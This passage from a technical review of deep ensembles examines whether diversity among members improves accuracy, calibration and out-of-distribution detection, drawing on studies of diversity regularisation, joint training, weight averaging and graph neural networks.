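The method was calibrated as well as a deep ensemble or better, with about a quarter of the parameters, although each prediction takes as much computation as the ensemble's. On ImageNet it was barely more accurate than a single network and was worse at detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training images. Şuteu and Şerban expected weak detection, because members that share a network can only reweight the features it already computes. The members can still weigh familiar features differently when a photograph is corrupted, but an unfamiliar object may require features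 that none of them has.

The normalisation method's largest reported advantage is less certain. With a wide network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, its calibration error on ordinary images is 0.051, against 0.229 for the deep ensemble. But the deep ensemble's figure comes from an earlier paper, and in Şuteu and Şerban's corruption test the same kind of ensemble has an error of only 0.056 on slightly corrupted images, which should be harder. The results under the strongest corruption give a fairer comparison, with the normalisation method having a calibration error of 0.065 against 0.167 and being 3.6 points more accurate. With a ResNet-50, the calibration errors were closer, at 0.202 against 0.221, and the deep ensemble was 1.2 points more accurate.

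## Does more diversity make an ensemble more accurate?

In several of the experiments so far, the most diverse ensemble was not the most accurate. Increasing diversity usually makes each member somewhat worse, so the ensemble improves only if diversity rises by more than the members' average loss does. In the largest test of this trade-off, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using an extra term in the training loss to reward or penalise diversity on the training images. The outcome depended on the size of the networks.

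The experiments used four measures of diversity. The variance and the loss gap (average member loss minus ensemble loss) depend only on the probabilities that members give the correct class. Mutual information and a related measure, the divergence of each member's prediction from the average of the others, depend on the probabilities of all classes. Each ensemble had four members, or three on ImageNet, all with the same architecture. The small networks were ResNet8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet18, VGG, DenseNet and WideResNet. In the table, "better" and "worse" mean that accuracy was more than two standard errors above or below that of an ordinary deep ensemble.

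| Networks | Diversity term | Ensembles | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Rewards diversity | 86 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Small | Penalises diversity | 82 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Large | Rewards diversity | 134 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Large | Penalises diversity | 155 | 24% | 50% | 26% |

(The paper also gives a slightly different count for the first row, 66 of 85.)

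Rewarding diversity usually helped ensembles of small networks and usually harmed ensembles of large ones. This contrast is more informative than the exact percentages, because Abe and colleagues count an ensemble separately at each strength of the diversity term, and testing more extreme strengths would have produced more failures. For small networks, the result also depended on how diversity was measured. Rewarding variance improved all 20 ensembles, while rewarding divergence from the other members improved 10 of 23 and harmed 11. For large networks, every measure harmed at least half of the ensembles.

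On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet18s reached 71.49% accuracy. Rewarding the loss gap lowered accuracy to 71.10% at a moderate strength and 70.16% at the strongest setting. Slightly penalizing diversity gave 71.37%. The difference from the ordinary ensemble is probably within the noise, although these runs have no error bars.

The same reversal appeared in fully connected networks trained on a table of forest data rather than images. Rewarding diversity improved the smallest networks, with two layers of 32 units, and harmed the largest, with eight layers of 1,024 units, at every strength of the reward.

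### Why large networks lose accuracy

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's loss is 0.01, so diversity can reduce it by at most 0.01, because a loss cannot fall below zero. If one member drops to 0.30, the averaged probability falls to 0.645 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.44. Diversity rises from zero to 0.17, but the average member loss rises more, from 0.01 to 0.61.

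Large networks make many confident, correct predictions. On ImageNet's validation images, about 55% of a ResNet50 ensemble's predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. A diversity term would do no harm if it changed only the errors. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which diversity-trained ensembles disagreed most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was true of small networks too, but they make more wrong or uncertain predictions, so they have more to gain from disagreement.

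Diversity can help when members make errors, as in the earlier sea lion example. If two members both assign a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for "cow" and 0.4 for "dog", the ensemble wrongly predicts "cow". If the second member assigns its 0.6 to "camel" instead, the average is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 each for "cow" and "camel", so the ensemble correctly predicts "dog".

The loss on this photograph is 0.92 before and after the change, because the probability of "dog" stays at 0.4. The variance and the loss gap are therefore zero in both cases, so a term based on either does not encourage the change. A term based on the whole prediction does, but it would equally reward a confident, correct member for moving to "camel".

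Evidence from ordinary ensembles also suggests that accuracy depends on whether members make the same mistakes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) compared members from different random starts with members that lie in one low-loss region of weight space. With ResNet and VGG networks, members from the same region gave the same wrong answer about twice as often, and their ensembles were less accurate. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that ensembling can help some groups of people more than others, largely because the members' predictions are more diverse for some groups.

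If this explanation is right, large networks should tolerate diversity better when they predict unrestricted numbers rather than probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if one member lowers its probability from 0.99, the others can barely raise theirs to compensate. Unrestricted outputs can compensate, since 0.7 from one member and 1.3 from another average to 1. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. The task was still image recognition, so the difference came from the loss and the form of the outputs.

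Label smoothing gave weaker support. It makes a network less confident by moving a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. This reduced the harm from rewarding diversity, but more diversity still meant lower accuracy.

Training with squared error does not guarantee that more diversity helps either. Diffusion models usually train with a form of squared error, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tried to make ensembles of diffusion models more diverse by enlarging the members' random initial weights. The members' outputs became more diverse, but the ensembles still did not improve on single models.

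### Stronger members or more varied ones

Two architectures can be equally accurate and still make different errors, so combining them should work better than combining two copies of either. Abe and colleagues tested this with 304 separately trained networks. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar performance, and compared them with ensembles of a single architecture.

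Among ensembles with the same average member loss, the mixed ones were generally slightly better. But the best ensembles overall had the strongest members, even though strong networks make very similar predictions. Using four strong networks improved the ensemble more than choosing four weak ones that disagreed.

The opposite holds for random forests, where the best forest was also the most diverse. Abe and colleagues gradually widened a simple classifier of handwritten digits to find where the relationship changes. Wider classifiers always made better ensembles. At first the improvement came from greater diversity, but once the members were wide enough to fit every training example, diversity fell and the improvement came from better members. Ensembles of ResNets changed similarly as the networks became wider or deeper.

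*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally accurate networks consistently disagreed less when added capacity made them more accurate, but their disagreement barely changed when it did not. This suggests that members converge because they become more accurate, and that size alone does not make them converge.

These comparisons are evidence against sacrificing members' accuracy for diversity, but not against diversity itself, since the mixed ensembles did better whenever the members were equally accurate. They also don't account for compute limits, which can rule out using a larger network instead of a more diverse ensemble.

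Abe and colleagues did not study methods that diversify weights, features or gradients, and their conclusion about the diversity term applies to disagreement on labelled training data. However, their review of earlier work is consistent with that conclusion. Among methods that diversify members using only the training set, the largest reported accuracy gain over a deep ensemble was below two percentage points.

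### Training members on their joint loss

If diversity terms are hard to tune, an obvious alternative is to train the members directly on the loss of their averaged prediction and let training find the right amount. This turns out to be an extreme case of rewarding diversity. Consider the objective

(1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss

which equals the average member loss minus β times the diversity. Like λ in negative correlation learning, β runs from independent training at 0 to purely joint training at 1. Abe and colleagues used this objective for their ImageNet runs, and Jeffares and colleagues compared its two ends on the same dataset.

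| β | Three ResNet18s, Abe and colleagues | Five ResNet18s, Jeffares and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 71.37% | |
| 0 (independent) | 71.49% | 68.10% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% | |
| 0.9 | 70.16% | |
| 1 (joint) | | 62.74% |

The two columns come from different training set-ups, so only the differences within each column are comparable. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points at β = 0.9 and by 5.4 points at β = 1. Jeffares and colleagues also found that most of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 occurs close to β = 1. On ImageNet, joint training was worse for all eight architectures they tried, by 4.2 to 13.6 points. They prove that the objective has no lower bound when β is greater than 1, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely by making members worse.

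Their explanation is learner collusion, the offsetting shifts mentioned earlier. If two members both predict 10.5 for a target of 10, and one then adds 5 to all its predictions while the other subtracts 5, the joint loss stays at 0.25 but the measured diversity rises from zero to 25. The shifts add no information, and neither member is now accurate on its own.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this on four tabular datasets where the task is to predict a number. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's squared error. They then subtracted from each member's predictions its average deviation from the ensemble, which removes constant shifts like the one above without changing the ensemble's predictions. Near β = 1, this typically removed about half of the diversity. Leaving out some members at test time also harmed jointly trained ensembles much more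 than independent ones, as expected if the members' errors had been cancelling. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training widened the gap between training and test loss.

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) object in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* that members gain nothing by colluding. In the example, the shifts raise both the average member loss and the diversity by 25, so the joint loss is unchanged. I think their arithmetic is right, and the joint loss does not reward offsetting errors. But it does not penalise them either, whereas independent training penalises each member for its own error. Under the joint loss, errors that cancel on the training set can therefore accumulate, and they may not cancel on new inputs.

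Their other argument is an experiment in which joint training works. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds from recordings of brain activity, using 100 recordings of the same sound for each prediction. Joint training, which averages the logits before computing the loss, gave 64.1% accuracy (averaged over the classes). Averaging the recordings themselves gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the probabilities afterwards gave 11.3%. On another task, recognising imagined digits, joint training was less accurate than averaging afterwards, at 41.8% against 52.6%.

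This experiment is weak evidence about ensembles because one network processes all the recordings. Every "member" has the same weights, so the network cannot add 5 to one member's output and subtract 5 from another's. The experiment shows that a joint loss can work when this simplest form of collusion is impossible.

### Members that stop learning

Joint training can also fail before overfitting becomes an issue. In November 2026, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, traced the problem to how the joint loss divides the training signal. When an ensemble averages probabilities, member i's share of the signal from an example is

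rᵢ = pᵢ(y) / sum over j of pⱼ(y)

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that the member gives the correct class. If two members give it 0.99 and 0.01, their shares are 99% and 1%. The member that is wrong has the most to learn, but the joint loss barely corrects it, because the other member already makes the average fairly good. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation. It resembles winner-takes-all training.

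The experiments used ensembles of eight language models answering multiple-choice questions. The members of each ensemble shared a frozen model and differed only in small trainable additions. After purely joint training of one Llama model, one member had a share below 1% on 75% of the 10,042 test questions. On Qwen3-4B, purely joint training ended with the highest joint loss of the six settings tested, even on the training data. Overfitting cannot explain that result, because an overfitted ensemble would have a low training loss.

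A small amount of independent training fixes the problem. At β = 0.9 on the scale used above (0.1 in Lin and colleagues, who reverse the scale), the individual losses make up a tenth of the objective. Each of eight members then gets at least 1.25% of the signal from every example, which is a tenth of an equal share. Compared with purely joint training, this mix lowered the joint loss on held-out questions for all four language models, and substantially for three. The problem was milder in more capable models, whose members all give the correct answer a reasonable probability from the start.

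Both accounts may be correct for different networks. Jeffares and colleagues found a larger gap between training and test loss in image classifiers trained from scratch, while Lin and colleagues found poor training loss in adapted language models. They agree that members need some individual training but differ on how much. Making it 10% of the mixture was enough to fix the language models, but on ImageNet the same mixture was still 1.3 points less accurate than fully independent training.

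### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

A milder form of joint optimisation keeps the training loss unchanged and uses the ensemble's performance only to choose settings. People usually tune a single network and copy its settings to every member. But the best settings for one network may limit overfitting more than an ensemble needs, because averaging removes some of the errors that overfitting causes.

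In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tested this on four tasks with ensembles of four or eight networks. They first tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, using the validation loss of either a single network or the whole ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's test error.

| Task | Tuned for one network | Tuned for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
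| CIFAR-10 images | 4.09% | 4.12% |
| Graphs | 19.22% | 18.47% |
| Forest cover types | 3.31% | 3.16% |
| News articles | 7.55% | 7.55% |

The ensemble did best with a weaker penalty on the first three tasks and with the same penalty on the news articles. The gains in accuracy were modest, and finding the best penalty requires training an ensemble for each candidate setting.

Early stopping gave more consistent results and adds little overhead if the members train side by side. Normally each member stops when its own validation loss has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, here ten. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead let all members continue until the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving. The members trained for longer, and the ensemble's error was lower on every task.

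With longer training, diversity rose on the news articles, fell on the forest data and hardly changed on the other two tasks, so the ensembles' gain in accuracy is hard to credit to greater diversity. The individual members also made fewer classification errors, which may account for much of the gain. Giving each member a separate validation set, so that the members trained on slightly different data, produced the worst ensembles. This left no common validation data for deciding when to stop training the ensemble as a whole.

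### Does targeting hard examples avoid the problem?

Abe and colleagues suggest that better methods would have to encourage diversity only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. SED's example weights are an attempt to do this. In a batch with a mean loss of 0.5, the image on which both members give the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5², or 0.04. At that weight, the disagreement loss overcomes the label loss only if its strength λ exceeds about 0.5. If every image had the batch's average weight of 2, a λ of about 0.01 would be enough, so the weighting raises the λ needed to disturb this confident, correct prediction by a factor of about 50.

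This protection lasts only while the batch contains substantial errors, because SED's weights grow without limit as the mean loss falls. Large networks soon make few such errors on the training data, and those that remain may not resemble their test errors. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 50,000 training images and 500 of 10,000 test images. The training images most similar to those 500 test images are probably ones the network has learned to fit, so their loss is low and SED gives them little weight. Measuring each training image's difficulty with a network that did not train on it would reveal more errors like those on the test set, but would require training extra networks.

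The published results don't show that targeting hard examples improves accuracy on ordinary data. SED's five-member ensemble was about as accurate as a single model on ordinary ImageNet images, and its 50-member ensemble was less accurate. Yunis found no significant benefit from weighting hard tokens in language models, although most of that test used unfamiliar text. Neither experiment compares disagreement concentrated on hard examples with the same amount spread evenly across all examples, so it remains unclear whether targeting at least reduces the harm to accuracy.

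### Accuracy on shifted data

The argument against diversity is weaker when the test data differ from the training data. A network that classifies 85% of ordinary images correctly may classify only 38% of the photographs in ImageNet-A correctly, so there are many more errors that diversity could correct and fewer correct predictions that it could make wrong.

Not every shift changes the outcome. Abe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images of the same ten classes, and rewarding diversity again harmed the large networks. This shift is mild, since the creators of CIFAR-10.1 tried to copy the original test set. In the comparison of mixed architectures, ensembles with the strongest members were also best on ImageNet-C's corrupted images and on CINIC-10, another shifted test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. None of the three sets was designed so that a misleading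 cue would stop predicting the class.

Diversity helps more when the training data contain many misleading cues that fail independently. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* explains this with a model in which each network relies on two reliable cues and three misleading ones. All three misleading cues must point to the same wrong class to outvote the reliable ones. If each has a 30% chance of pointing to a particular wrong class, the chance that all three do is 2.7%. Adding a second network that uses different cues gives the ensemble four reliable cues and six misleading ones. At least five of the six must now point to the same wrong class to outvote the reliable cues, so the chance falls to 1.1% even if both networks keep using misleading cues.

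The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, each accompanied by 32 coloured patches. In training, every patch's colour matches the digit. At test time, each match breaks with probability p. The researchers trained two networks that differed only in their random initialisation and added their outputs.

| p | First network | Second network | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
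| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

The ensemble gained about 7 points at p = 0.70 and less than 3 at p = 0.90, where so many patches are wrong that the cues no longer cancel well. It gained little with a single misleading colour instead of 32, because both networks learned the same cue.

More realistic evidence comes from CLIP, an image network pretrained on a large outside collection of captioned pictures. The researchers compared the pretrained network, a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, and a third network whose weights are the average of the other two networks' weights. The last column gives the average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

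| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Averaged weights | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Averaged weights, less confident fine-tuning | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Combined, the two networks were 0.4 points more accurate than the better one alone on ordinary images and 4.9 points more accurate on shifted ones. This is the clearest case of a combination that helps mainly on shifted images. But the networks differ because one learned from a huge outside dataset, so the result does not show that a method restricted to the training set could create equally useful differences.

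The last row shows that confidence matters too. The fine-tuned network was right on 37% of ImageNet-A's images, but its average confidence there was above 70%. In the dog example, suppose the numbers are raw scores and the first member is overconfident, with scores three times as large, at 1.8 for "cow" and 1.2 for "dog". Averaging these with the second member's 0.6 for "camel" and 0.4 for "dog" gives 0.9 for "cow" and 0.8 for "dog", so the ensemble wrongly answers "cow". Fine-tuning with label smoothing and blended training images reduced this problem and added 1.9 points on the shifted sets.

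Weak members can also cancel the benefit of diversity. In the paper's theoretical model, adding a network that has learned no reliable cues can make the ensemble worse than the better network alone. A diversity method that pushes a member away from every reliable cue would have the same effect, no matter how much its mistakes differed from those of the other members.

Methods that use only the training set have produced smaller gains under distribution shift, and it is unclear whether disagreement between members caused them. SharpBalance has no disagreement loss, and SED's gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R disappeared when all members trained on every batch. The exception is Waterbirds, where a single cue dominates, so different random initializations add little and a method that forces members to disagree can help most.

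## Does more diversity improve uncertainty estimates?

An ensemble that is no more accurate than a single network could still be worth the extra computation if it better indicated when to trust a prediction. People want this for three purposes: calibrated confidence on familiar data, calibrated confidence under shift (for example, when photographs are blurred or come from another source), and detection of inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Detection only requires a score that ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

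Averaging helps calibration mainly by lowering confidence. The top probability in an averaged prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members choose different classes. This corrects the overconfidence common in single networks. But if the members are already well calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident, because it lowers confidence while usually raising accuracy.

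On familiar data, temperature scaling can also improve uncertainty estimates with much less compute. It divides a trained network's logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, which changes the network's confidence but not its accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this kind of adjustment a strong baseline on familiar data, but one that deteriorates under shift. Diversity can therefore help more under shift and in detection.

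The CIFAR-10 experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, discussed earlier for their comparison of a single network with a deep ensemble, also tested MC Dropout and BatchEnsemble, two ensemble methods that need fewer computing resources. MC Dropout makes several predictions with one network, switching off random units each time, and averages them. BatchEnsemble uses members that share most of their weights.

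| Measure | Single network | BatchEnsemble | MC Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, ordinary images | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| Mutual information, ordinary images | – | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Mutual information, corrupted images | – | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
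| Mutual information, house numbers | – | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

Ensembles whose members disagreed more were better calibrated on both ordinary and corrupted images, but they were not always better at detecting out-of-distribution images. MC Dropout's members disagreed 12 times as much as BatchEnsemble's on images of house numbers, yet neither method detected these images better than a single network.

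BatchEnsemble's members barely differed on any of the three sets, and the ensemble performed much like a single network. Each member multiplies every entry of a shared weight matrix by two numbers of its own, one for the entry's input and one for its output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.01 million numbers instead of 4 million. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights available to such members are a vanishingly small part of those available to independent networks. This does not by itself prove that the members must behave alike, and Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors got better results with larger networks trained for 250 to 375 passes instead of 75.

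### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Rearranging the earlier definition of mutual information splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into the members' own doubt and their disagreement:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information

The table applies this to three photographs, two members and two classes, "cow" and "camel".

| Photograph | Probability of "cow", member 1 | Probability of "cow", member 2 | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
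|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, members unsure | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar, members in conflict | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Familiar | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The two unfamiliar photographs have the same total entropy, but the first photograph's entropy comes almost entirely from uncertainty in the individual members' predictions, while the second's comes mostly from disagreement between members.

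Mutual information ranks the familiar photograph as more suspicious than the one on which both members are uncertain, whereas total entropy ranks them correctly. Members can disagree strongly only when their predictions are confident, so a detector that relies on disagreement alone can miss inputs on which every member is uncertain.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related criticism, that mutual information understates disagreement when the members' predictions differ but each is spread across several classes. Other measures compare the members pair by pair, but researchers have not yet established on standard tests whether these detect unfamiliar inputs better.

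### Do members disagree more on shifted data?

The usual case for disagreement as a warning sign is that the training data constrain the members' predictions on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. The group that later trained the 574 ensembles in the previous section tested this directly. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measure the uncertainty of a prediction as

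U = 1 − sum over classes of p(c)²

The ensemble's U also splits into two parts, the average U of its members and the variance of their predictions. The ensemble's U is 0.5 for both unfamiliar photographs above. The average U is 0.48 and the variance is 0.02 when the members are unsure, compared with 0.095 and 0.405 when they are in conflict.

Variance was higher on shifted images, as earlier work had found. But the members' predictions were also less certain there, which could by itself explain the increase. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty. If lack of constraint causes the disagreement, variance should still be higher on the shifted images.

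Disagreement among ensemble members added little information beyond the uncertainty each member already expressed. Across ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, the variance between members' predictions was almost the same for familiar and shifted images when the members' own uncertainty was equal. Any differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

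The figures from Zamyatin and colleagues support the same conclusion. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, makes up 27% of their deep ensemble's total entropy on ordinary images, 30% on corrupted images and 33% on images of house numbers. Total entropy is six times as high on house numbers as on ordinary images, so most of the increase comes from uncertainty in the individual members' predictions.

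The shifted images in Abe and colleagues' experiments all belonged to familiar classes, so the result is better evidence about calibration under shift than about OOD detection. The result is also limited to ordinary deep ensembles. They show that exact Bayesian inference does produce extra variance on OOD data, even after the same kind of control, so a better way of creating ensemble members might too.

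### Comparison with a larger network

Abe and colleagues also asked whether one larger network could give the same benefits. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. As with squared error, the gain from averaging is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. For the photograph on which the two members disagree, their average score is 0.905 and the ensemble's is 0.5, a gain of 0.405, whichever class is right.

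Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble of four ResNet18s and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newer CIFAR-10.1 images. They then calculated, image by image, how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so both models mostly helped with the same images.

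Part of that correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet18, and almost any better model will improve on it where it was badly wrong. The controls are more informative. The improvements from two ensembles of equal performance, or from two single networks, were about as similar to each other as those from the ensemble and the wider network, so the ensemble was not correcting a special kind of mistake.

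For calibration under shift, they compared ensembles with 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. Ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted images than single networks with similar calibration on unshifted images. This is compatible with the large improvement in the table from Zamyatin and colleagues, where the deep ensemble was also much better calibrated than its single network on unshifted images. An ensemble is usually better calibrated under shift than its own members, but a better single network can match it.

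### Is disagreement useful for detecting new classes?

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50s on 200 of ImageNet's classes. They tested them on nine out-of-distribution datasets of images from outside those classes, including animals and plants, textures, medical images and random noise. The ensemble's classification error was 16.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% for its members.

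The table compares several scores by AUROC and by the false positive rate (lower is better) at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. One of the scores, energy, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It reflects the overall level of the logits, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities. For example, logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and −1, but the energies are −6.02 and −3.02.

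| Score | Networks | AUROC, all nine sets | False positives, all nine sets | AUROC, iNaturalist | False positives, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.896 | 59.2% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.908 | 46.2% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.820 | 90.1% |
| Total entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.911 | 57.2% |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.917 | 52.3% |
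| Average energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.924 | 40.1% |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. This happened because, as in the worked example, the individual members were unsure about most unfamiliar images, which left little room for confident disagreement. Adding mutual information to the average member entropy, which gives the total entropy, made almost no difference overall, although it helped on textures and hurt on iNaturalist.

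The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. Its images show unknown classes and were chosen because a trained ResNet is confident on them. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images, so their disagreement could be detected. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for detecting confident mistakes, which a single network does not flag.

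The ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than its members did, even though disagreement is such a weak signal. Xia and Bouganis's explanation is that each member is a detector with its own errors, and averaging the detectors cancels some of them. Suppose one network wrongly has a higher entropy on a familiar image (0.9) than on an unfamiliar one (0.7), while another has 0.1 and 0.8. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.75, which puts the two images in the right order. Diversity helps here because the members make different errors as detectors, and no score has to measure their disagreement.

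The choice of score mattered at least as much as the number of networks. The energy score from one network had a higher average AUROC than any entropy score from an ensemble of five. But on classes that closely resemble the familiar ones, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.782 for a single network's entropy and 0.797 for the ensemble's total entropy.

### Graph networks gain mostly from better averages

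All of these results are about images. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (May 2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested five-member deep ensembles on graphs, which are data made of linked items, such as road networks and molecules. Most graph neural networks use message passing, in which each item, or node, repeatedly updates its representation using those of its neighbours.

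The table covers six of the eight datasets. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, and lower values are better for both the loss and the calibration error.

| Dataset | Task | Loss, one network | Loss, ensemble | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classes | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 | Classes | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
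| MolHIV | Classes | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews | Numbers | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | Numbers | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9, 5% sample | Numbers | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

The ensembles assigned the correct answers less than 1% more likelihood than a single network did on the classification tasks, and typically about 5% more on the regression tasks. The corresponding gain in computer vision is around 20%. Gains were similarly small for ensembles of ten networks, and they stayed below 3% in tests on deliberately shifted data.

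Vieira and colleagues investigated why the ensembles improved on the regression tasks. Each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 12, each with a variance of 4, the total is 4 + 1 = 5, where the 1 comes from their disagreement. To test how much disagreement mattered, they kept the ensemble's averaged mean but either removed the disagreement term from the variance or replaced the total variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and the QM9 sample, the loss hardly changed. The ensembles had improved because their average predictions were more accurate, which explains how the loss on QM9 could fall while calibration got worse. On Chameleon, disagreement contributed somewhat more.

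The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. Guessing the same average speed and spread everywhere gave a loss of 1.37. The ensemble's point predictions were more accurate than this constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4, but its loss was 2.39 because it was far too confident. A single network had a loss of 2.51, so averaging five barely helped. A Bayesian version of the network reached 1.32, which shows that this kind of network can produce more useful uncertainty estimates.

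Vieira and colleagues trace the lack of disagreement to message passing, which makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. Every member also fits the training labels, so the members agree at the labelled nodes and cannot drift far apart between them. When the fit is exact, they prove that

total variance of the members' predictions ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ limits how much a member's predictions vary between neighbours on average, measured by the sum of squared differences across links. E is the smallest such sum for predictions that fit the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to the labelled ones.

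In a chain of three nodes with labels of 0 and 4 at the ends, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 2, so E is 2² + 2² = 8. For this chain, λ is 2. If ρ is 10, the variance at the middle node can be at most (10 − 8)/2 = 1, however many members the ensemble has.

The bound is consistent with the Chameleon result. Linked nodes in that dataset tend to have different values, which forces the predictions to vary more and allows more disagreement. But the bound covers only predictions about nodes, so it does not explain the small gains on whole molecules.

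A smoothing architecture is thus another reason different random starts may not produce different predictions. Averaging the members' weights generally gave a worse network than a single member, which suggests that the weights differed even though the predictions were nearly the same.

### Diversity can disappear during training

An ensemble that begins with diverse members may lose that diversity during training. In *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) trained ensembles of 100 output heads on one shared network and tracked the variance of the heads' predictions on CIFAR-10. In some experiments, but not all, the variance was high early in training and then fell close to zero.

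Once the heads have converged on the same predictions, mutual information is near zero for every input, and total entropy is only slightly higher than the entropy of one head. The ensemble still has 100 members, and a user who looks only at its averaged predictions would not notice the loss of diversity.

The method in the paper gives one way to detect the problem. It multiplies each class's probability by

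1 − exp( −μ / (kσ) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for that class, and k sets how strongly disagreement counts. If μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.2, the factor is 0.95 at k = 1 and 0.63 at k = 3. If σ is only 0.001, the factor is practically 1 at both settings. When changing k has no effect on the uncertainty estimates, the members have stopped disagreeing.

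Gillis and colleagues present these results as preliminary. Heads on a shared network are also more likely to converge than separate networks, because they receive the same features and usually the same batches. Still, someone who measured diversity only at the start of training, or inferred it from the number of members, would miss the collapse.

### Too much disagreement causes false alarms

Forcing ensemble members apart can prevent collapse, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires members to agree on familiar inputs as well as disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the members disagree on 90% of the unfamiliar images and 2% of the familiar ones. Flagging every disagreement catches 45 unfamiliar images and raises 19 false alarms. If stronger training for diversity raises disagreement on familiar images to 20%, there are 190 false alarms, and most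 flagged images are familiar. The heads that Steger and colleagues trained to disagree on training images had an extreme form of this problem.

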